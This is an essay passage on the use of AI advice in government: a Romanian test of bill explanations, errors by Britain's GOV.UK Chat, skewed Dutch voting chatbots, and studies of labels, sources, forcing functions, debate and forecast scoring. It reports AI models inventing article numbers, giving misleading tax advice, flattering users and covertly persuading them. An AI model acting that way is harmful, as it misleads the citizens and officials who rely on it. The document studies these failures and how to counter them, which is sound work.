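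Another language model compared these texts with the real explanations and scored them from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for overall closeness, coverage of the same arguments, and agreement on facts such as dates and article numbers.

| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
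| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the problem most clearly. It came first for overall closeness, but its texts contained invented article numbers, wrong dates and institutions that did not fit. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because readers are less likely to check the details of a text that has the right structure and vocabulary. The models did best on laws that followed a standard pattern, such as those carrying out European Union directives. They did worst on proposals with a local political motive, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution. For these, they gave plausible-sounding general reasons unrelated to the politicians' motives.

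The marks may partly reflect presentation. Longer texts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.56, and the three best models wrote at least about twice as much as the others. Lucau and Voicu acknowledge that the judge may have favoured length. The judge never gave a mark below 3, and the sample of 15 proposals is small. Lucau and Voicu did not show the texts to legislators, so the competence trap is a prediction about readers that nobody has yet tested in a parliament.

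An official explanation is the case a bill's supporters make for it, and a model can reproduce that case perfectly whether or not the bill is a good idea. The test therefore measured how well a model can justify a decision that someone else has already made. That skill is useful to a busy official, but it is different from advising a legislator how to vote.

### Advice to citizens

Governments also offer machine answers to the public. Britain's GOV.UK Chat went live on 15 May 2026 and draws on 80,000 pages of official guidance. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, it was reportedly 90 per cent accurate in testing, meaning one answer in ten did not match official guidance in every detail. The minister responsible, Ian Murray, called it much more accurate than human staff. To support that claim, someone would have to put the same questions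 to call-centre workers and mark their answers by the same standard.

Ninety per cent accuracy is less reassuring for someone with a complicated problem. If errors were independent, a person who asked ten questions would have about a 35 per cent chance that all ten answers were fully accurate.

The tax expert Dan Neidle tried the service and found several misleading answers. He asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot answered that he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact, people lose eligibility at a well-known £100,000 threshold. The chatbot's reason was more dangerous than its conclusion, because a user who believed there was no limit would expect to keep the benefit after the next pay rise as well.

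The government says that the service gives information about public services rather than guidance. Neidle replied that it "gives the impression it provides advice". The distinction means little to someone who asks whether to accept a pay rise and receives a confident answer under the government's name. That name is part of the presentation. People reasonably trust it because official guidance is usually right, but this trust also makes a wrong answer harder to doubt.

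Voting advice is a more sensitive case. Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots and warned voters not to rely on them. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever views they were given. One party was on the far right and the other on the left, so the chatbots were not simply biased toward one side. A voter who saw only one answer could not have noticed the pattern.

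### The case for consulting machines

People in government also make mistakes, so these failures do not show that governments would do better without machines. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan proposes a "competence principle", under which a government presumptively wrongs its citizens if it takes away their liberty or seriously harms their prospects through incompetent decisions. If he is right, a government has a duty to choose good methods as well as to try hard. It would then have to consult a machine that had proved more reliable than its present advisers, unless it had a strong reason not to.

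Evidence about human judgement gives this argument some force. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into small schools after research found that many of the best schools were small. Many of the worst schools were small too, because averages vary more when there are fewer pupils. A simple program could have caught the error. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that greater expertise made political forecasters more confident but not more accurate, and that even crude statistical rules did at least as well as the experts. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction in 136 studies, most of them in medicine and psychology. The mechanical methods did better in about half of the studies and about as well in most of the others.

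Some of the evidence is weaker than commonly believed. A famous study found that Israeli judges granted parole more often just after a meal and less often as the next break approached, suggesting that hunger and fatigue affected their decisions. Critics pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last in each session, so the order of cases may explain part of the pattern.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models. The mechanical methods in Grove's review were mostly fixed formulas that gave the same answer to the same facts. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options, as the business researchers found when they tested ChatGPT. A chatbot does not get tired, but it shares some of the human inconsistency that made formulas attractive.

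A harder limit on machine advice is how predictable its subject is. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that expert judgement is reliable when a field has stable patterns and people have had enough practice to learn them. They did not count long-term political forecasting among such fields. Formulas can beat people where patterns are weak, because formulas apply those patterns consistently. But if the past contains no pattern that predicts the effect of a reform, a machine cannot learn one, however much text it is trained on.

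Defenders of machine advice can reply that they need only a better adviser, not a perfect one. They can add that correcting an error once may correct it in every copy of the system, while each new minister has to learn from scratch. This is an advantage for tax calculations and benefit rules, but it depends on someone finding the error, which may take a generation for a pension reform.

### What a government owes the people it binds

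Even if a machine gave better advice on most questions, the philosopher David Estlund's argument is that this would not give it any right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he discusses the old idea that the wisest should govern and accepts, for the sake of argument, that some people know better than others what a country should do. He replies to such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor who knows that someone should exercise more has no authority to order them to.

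Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, even if some of them have identified the experts correctly. They can also reasonably disagree about whether a machine is an expert. Citizens who want lower taxes and citizens who want better public services may judge the same machine by different results, so its record will not persuade everyone that its advice should bind them.

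John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, adapts this argument to computers. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions and shape how people can respond to them. He thinks a legitimate process must tend to produce good results and also be one that people can understand and take part in. His main worry is opacity, because the systems that offer the greatest benefits may be those whose reasoning is hardest to follow. A government that used them could lose legitimacy even as its decisions became more accurate. Refusing to use them would mean giving up the benefits, and Danaher doubts that human review or better explanations would fully solve the problem.

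A critic could say that this objection would also rule out relying on human experts. Few citizens can follow the models a central bank uses to set interest rates, and ministers often rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot reproduce. But a parliamentary committee can ask the bank's governor what would have changed the decision. Other economists can dispute the answer, and the governor has a reputation to lose.

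A language model can answer such questions too, probably more patiently, but its answers are not enough. In the Romanian comparison, the models wrote convincing reasons for laws they had played no part in making, so a well-written reason is poor evidence of what led to a recommendation. People who want to challenge a decision need the reasons on which the government actually acted. If a court or a voter refutes one of those reasons, the government should have to reconsider, but it could easily get a replacement reason from the same machine.

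This difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, because a sound policy can still fail if the people who have to carry it out or live with it think that nobody responsible chose it. Stokel-Walker cites an August 2025 survey in which only 29 per cent of British respondents trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly.

### When a human makes the final decision

Governments usually answer these objections by saying that a person has the last word. This is a good answer to Estlund. An elected minister who chooses to follow a machine's advice still holds the authority, as with advice from a civil servant, and voters can remove the minister.

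Leaving the final decision to a person is a weaker answer to Danaher, because a minister who accepts a recommendation without understanding it cannot give citizens the reasons for it. How much that final decision matters then depends on whether the minister would ever reject a recommendation.

In the earlier example, an official gets 65 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a machine gets 80 right, and they disagree on 41. If the official overrules the machine only twice, the official accepts its answer on the other 39 questions where they disagreed. The official still signs every decision but has little effect on the result, since the number of correct decisions would rise only to 82 if both interventions were right and fall only to 78 if both were mistaken.

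When the machine is the better judge, deferring to it is usually the accurate choice, so an official who rarely disagrees with it is not necessarily negligent. A low rate of disagreement can mean that the advice is excellent or that the official has stopped checking it, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. If the machine's accuracy later fell to 55 per cent because the questions had changed, an inattentive official would go on approving its answers at the same rate.

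The two objections therefore imply conflicting roles for the official. To get the most accurate decisions, the official should seldom override a machine that has better judgment. To be answerable for a decision, the official needs a view that does not come from the machine, and enough time and information to act on it. Joanna Bryson, an ethicist at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that there must be "someone that can be held accountable who did what, when". A signature identifies that person, but does not show that they could have defended the decision or had any practical chance of making a different one.

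A minister's power to make the final decision is least useful when a machine has already shaped the information the decision rests on. A minister who receives a machine's recommendation to cap rents at least knows that there is something to reject. But if the machine summarizes 50,000 responses and leaves out the best argument against the cap, the minister may not know that anything is missing, and so may decide without considering it.

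## Measures that tie acceptance to quality

A measure ties acceptance to quality only if it lowers acceptance of bad advice more than of good advice. Making an official more suspicious of machine advice is easy, but suspicion alone does not improve decisions, because the official may reject good advice along with bad. Researchers call the aim of such measures appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

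People can reject wrong advice more often than right advice and still be mistaken in most of their rejections. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave correct advice 75 per cent of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials. They rejected about 39 per cent of its wrong advice and 28 per cent of its right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But right advice was three times as common, so more than two thirds of their rejections were mistakes. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

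If q is the share of advice that is good, a measure pays for itself when

(1 − q) × fall in acceptance of bad advice × harm from bad advice > q × fall in acceptance of good advice × benefit of good advice

When the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time (q = 75 per cent) and the stakes are equal, a measure has to lower acceptance of bad advice by more than three points for every point by which it lowers acceptance of good advice. When the adviser is right half the time, the measure has to lower acceptance of bad advice by more than one point for every such point. The time people spend on the measure is a further drawback.

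### Changing the answer

The simplest change is to make answers shorter. In the British persuasion experiments, models lost much of their influence when they were limited to the length and speed of human replies, but the experiments did not compare good advice with bad.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them answers from a fictional language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the model's answer as their own.

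| What the model provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

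When an answer has no sources, removing the explanation lowers acceptance more for right answers (11 points) than for wrong ones (4.6 points). When it has sources, the drop is larger for wrong answers (8.7 points) than for right ones (6.5 points). Marusich and colleagues also found that leaving out the explanation reduced reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and their participants had a table of facts about each case. Leaving out the explanation may therefore help mainly when readers have something else to check the answer against.

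Adding sources ties acceptance more closely to quality. When answers had no explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. With sources, people also spent about 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones, perhaps because they were sorting out a conflict between the answer and the source.

The benefit was limited. People still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. On questions the model got wrong, people answered correctly 37 per cent of the time when they opened a link and 24 per cent when they did not. They chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect who clicked. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong.

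The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant sources could do harm, as the false references in Deloitte's Australian report might have done. Sources also have to be easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five earlier studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A link to the row of a table that shows new building permits is more likely to meet that condition than a link to a 200-page housing report.

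Machine advice can also include a sign of how uncertain the model is. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested two ways of doing this, along with a third design. Its 400 participants answered a question, read advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. Another group saw the words to which the model had assigned a low probability highlighted. A third group read an argument that implied the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves. The table gives results for logical reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test, excluding cases in which people already agreed with the model.

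| Form of the advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

All three designs lowered acceptance of bad advice more than acceptance of good advice, but only the reminder reliably improved the ratio between the two. Highlighting lowered acceptance of good advice by 14 points and of bad advice by 18, although the drop for good advice could be due to chance. The two drops may be so close because highlighting shows how predictable each word was to the model, not how likely the claim is to be true. People's final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

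None of the designs clearly improved people's reliance on advice in a second task, in which they estimated quantities such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. When the advice left out the last step of the calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards a good estimate fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and towards a bad one from 85 to 57 per cent. The reminder may also lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

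A confidence figure for the whole answer may work better than highlighted words. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence made people rely on its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Questions that prompted people to reflect worked less well, because people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. A confidence figure helps only to the extent that it matches how often the AI is right. If the figure is 95 per cent for every answer, readers can't use it to decide which answers to trust.

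The adviser can also decline to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Withholding made people who considered themselves financially expert more likely to accept the advice they did get, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement, but it tended to make other people less likely to accept advice. The AI's advice was always appropriate and the researchers withheld it at random, so the less confident users lost good advice. An adviser that declined to answer only when it was likely to be wrong would keep people from accepting bad advice, but it would need a way to predict its errors.

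### Labels and disclosures

Many lawmakers want machine-written text to be labelled. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested the effect of such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the data rule out a change of more than about 2 points either way. Almost 95 per cent of the readers who saw the AI label believed it.

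Earlier evidence was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as their author. But a label cannot change much if readers already know that an AI wrote the argument. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). At least 98 per cent recognised it as an AI, whether or not they saw a label.

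Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a fuller disclosure. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label based on the European Union's design, and a third saw the same label with a card quoting the chatbot's instructions. The card showed which side the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been told to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the card. The card was estimated to reduce the chatbot's influence on all 60 policy issues.

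That is the largest reduction any warning has produced in these studies, but it does not show that people became better at judging advice. The card told people the chatbot's aim, but not which of its claims were true, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure whether people discounted false claims more than true ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about bias can also make people hold on to mistaken beliefs. Disclosing intent also harms honest campaigns, since participants who saw the card judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it.

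Warnings about a general fault are less effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat them as being in the right. A banner saying the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" slightly lowered their trust in it, but left them just as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not feel a general warning applies to their own case. The card in the British experiment named the side the chatbot was about to take, which may be why it worked better.

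### Deciding before reading the advice

A minister could write down a provisional decision before opening the machine's recommendation. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test, in which 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time.

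Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Taken together, these three designs reduced the share of people who chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested from 64 to 48 per cent. The share who found the right ingredient despite the AI's mistake rose from 8 to 27 per cent, though people with no AI did better, at 49 per cent.

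Over all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 56 per cent without them. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. This loss of 5 points on three quarters of the cases roughly cancelled the gain of 19 points on the quarter where the AI was wrong. The designs lowered acceptance of bad advice more than acceptance of good advice, but they barely improved overall accuracy because the AI was usually right.

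People also gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. Showing the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure was not reliably better than giving an explanation alone, which weakens the case for confidence figures.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Answering first also gives little protection against a persuasive conversation. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had all answered before their conversation with the model, and many still gave up correct answers they had felt almost certain of.

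If officials write down their own view before they see the machine's advice, an auditor can also calculate how much weight they gave the advice and, for questions with a known outcome, whether changing their view made them more accurate. For a hundred decisions, this takes little more than the time to write a few lines each, and nobody has to reject good advice.

### A second adviser arguing the other side

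When a machine makes a strong case for a bad policy, a second machine can look for the weak point. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a formal version of this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both models to win this zero-sum game.

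Debate rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater says that a rent cap reduced construction by 30 per cent in a city. The other replies that most of the fall came before the cap and points to the relevant line in the permit statistics. The judge can check that line without understanding housing economics. In a small test of the proposal, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters with opposing answers chose the pixels.

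Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote from. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. In this setting, judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

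An important advantage for the judges was a tool that marked which quotations really appeared in the story, so they could trust a quotation without reading the whole text. Questions about a story can also be answered from its text, but no text that a debater could quote contains the answer to what a pension reform will do in twenty years.

A later study comes closer to political advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about covid-19 more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after one adviser argued a single side. People with mainstream views gained more than sceptics. The researchers could tell which judgements were correct because scientists had already gathered evidence on the claims.

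A hypothetical example shows how much the accuracy of debate depends on checkable evidence. Suppose judges pick the right side 90 per cent of the time when a dispute turns on a fact they can check, and choose at random when it doesn't, because both sides argue equally well. If 80 per cent of disputes are checkable, the judges will be right 82 per cent of the time. If only 20 per cent are, they will be right 58 per cent of the time. Compared with following a single adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, a council that uses debate gains 2 percentage points of accuracy in the first case and loses 22 in the second, because the opponent argues just as skilfully against good advice.

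Long arguments are also a problem for debate. Beth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build a case with so many steps that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the false one, even when the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions. Their result is a proof about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how a minister would fare.

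In ordinary use, a second machine may simply give its own recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which people gave a company's AI a weight of 0.65 when it was their only adviser. When they also saw a recommendation from a personal AI, the weight on the company's AI fell to 0.37 and the personal AI received 0.28. The combined weight was still 0.65, so people relied on their own forecasts no more than before. Adding a second AI therefore helps mainly when its errors differ from those of the first.

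### Scoring forecasts apart from prose

A council can also ignore how well an adviser argues and keep a record of what it predicted. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the same squared penalty that developers can use to train calibrated models:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome again counts as 1 or 0, and a lower average score is better. Always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25.

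In an invented case, a council asks two advisers for probabilities on five questions about the coming year. One adviser sends only the numbers. The other sends a polished, confident essay with each answer.

| Event | Plain adviser | Eloquent adviser | Did it happen? | Plain score | Eloquent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation ends the year above 3% | 70% | 95% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Unemployment rises by summer | 60% | 90% | No | 0.36 | 0.81 |
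| The central bank cuts interest rates | 80% | 95% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Building permits fall | 60% | 95% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Borrowing exceeds the official forecast | 30% | 5% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Average | | | | 0.228 | 0.344 |

Both advisers favoured the correct answer on three questions and the wrong answer on two. The eloquent adviser did worse because it exaggerated its confidence, and it would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time. After the first, third and fourth questions, a reader of the essays would probably have thought the eloquent adviser was the better one.

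Five questions are too few to rule out luck. If the average gap between the advisers and its variation across questions stayed the same, the council would need about 25 unrelated questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Both advisers must answer the same questions, or one could improve its score by choosing easy ones.

The best experimental support for keeping records comes from Jones and colleagues. Students in their experiment relied less on a bad model only when they learned the correct answers after each conversation. Records can therefore help people choose between advisers. But the model's final advice was wrong in every case, so a good record also made students more likely to accept a reliable model's rare mistake.

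Students in that experiment learned whether single answers were right, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that a table of Brier scores would change what a minister does. A council also cannot score forecasts about a policy it rejects. But it can require forecasts that come due within a year, such as the number of building permits, before it reads the argument. The record takes time to become informative, and until then the council may give too little weight to a new and better adviser.

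### Rules for officials

The remaining measures are rules and proposals, and no experiment yet shows whether they lower acceptance of bad advice more than acceptance of good advice.

Several Irish government departments limit how staff may use AI. The Irish Times reports that the finance department's interim strategy bars AI from generating memos for government, ministers' speeches and replies to parliamentary questions, though staff may use it as an aid. The transport department prohibits its use in drafting such replies, but allows it to produce first drafts of some other documents for staff to review. The enterprise department allows it for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", and holds staff fully responsible for the result. The health department by default allows no official use without an approved business case.

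These rules make it harder for a fluent machine-written memo to reach a minister before an official has read it. They apply to useful and misleading drafts alike, so staff lose the time that a good draft would have saved. The rules also restrict the use of AI to write memos more tightly than its use to develop the advice in them. The public expenditure department, for example, lets staff use AI for background research, so a machine could leave out the best argument against a policy before an official starts writing.

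*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out five principles for policymaking in general: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Rigour is most closely tied to quality, because it requires officials to treat a model's output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources. The experiment with clickable sources suggests that checking can help, but that most people won't do it unless someone makes them. Control includes keeping the ability to do the work without the model, which an office needs to notice the model's mistakes. Transparency means disclosing more when a model has contributed to the substance of a policy than when it has corrected the grammar.

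Simulations in which language models play citizens need stricter rules, because their results look like measurements. Officials use them to see how a population might react to a policy. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, set three conditions. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, simulate people without their participation, or use simulations without accountability. Accountability includes independent validation, which whoever commissions the simulation does not control, and a formal way for affected people to challenge the result.

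Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, how they validated it, and where it has succeeded or failed in use. Such a report would give a minister some evidence of quality besides the on-screen display. Luo and colleagues warn that an imperfect result can gain authority simply by entering the official record, where it may become a baseline for later models. Participation and outside validation take time, so they would delay useful simulations as well as misleading ones.

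### Law and developers' thresholds

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference to persuasion in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They propose borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor, and extending disclosure to a chatbot's purpose and instructions. Since a campaign could misreport both, they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

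Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It targets bad influence without penalising good advice, but it leaves out much bad advice. A chatbot that argues confidently and at length for a harmful tax, without being designed to mislead, may not count as deceptive under the law, and the same is probably true of one that selects accurate facts to favour a sponsor.

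The Act also treats systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election, a referendum or people's votes. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Because the category depends on what a system is intended to do, it clearly includes a campaign's persuasion bot but may not include a general chatbot that a voter asks about the parties, even if the chatbot puts the same two parties first for almost everyone.

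Developers have set their own limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, originally listed persuasion among the capabilities the company tracked. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and use, including restrictions on political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings.

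A developer is supposed to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold of this kind, and the effect on advice depends on which safeguards the developer chooses. Making the model less persuasive in general would lead people to accept less of its good advice too, while blocking covert campaigns would not affect people who ask the model an honest question. Neither safeguard would stop a model from giving ordinary bad advice in its usual confident style, because a model can do that with persuasive skill far below the threshold.
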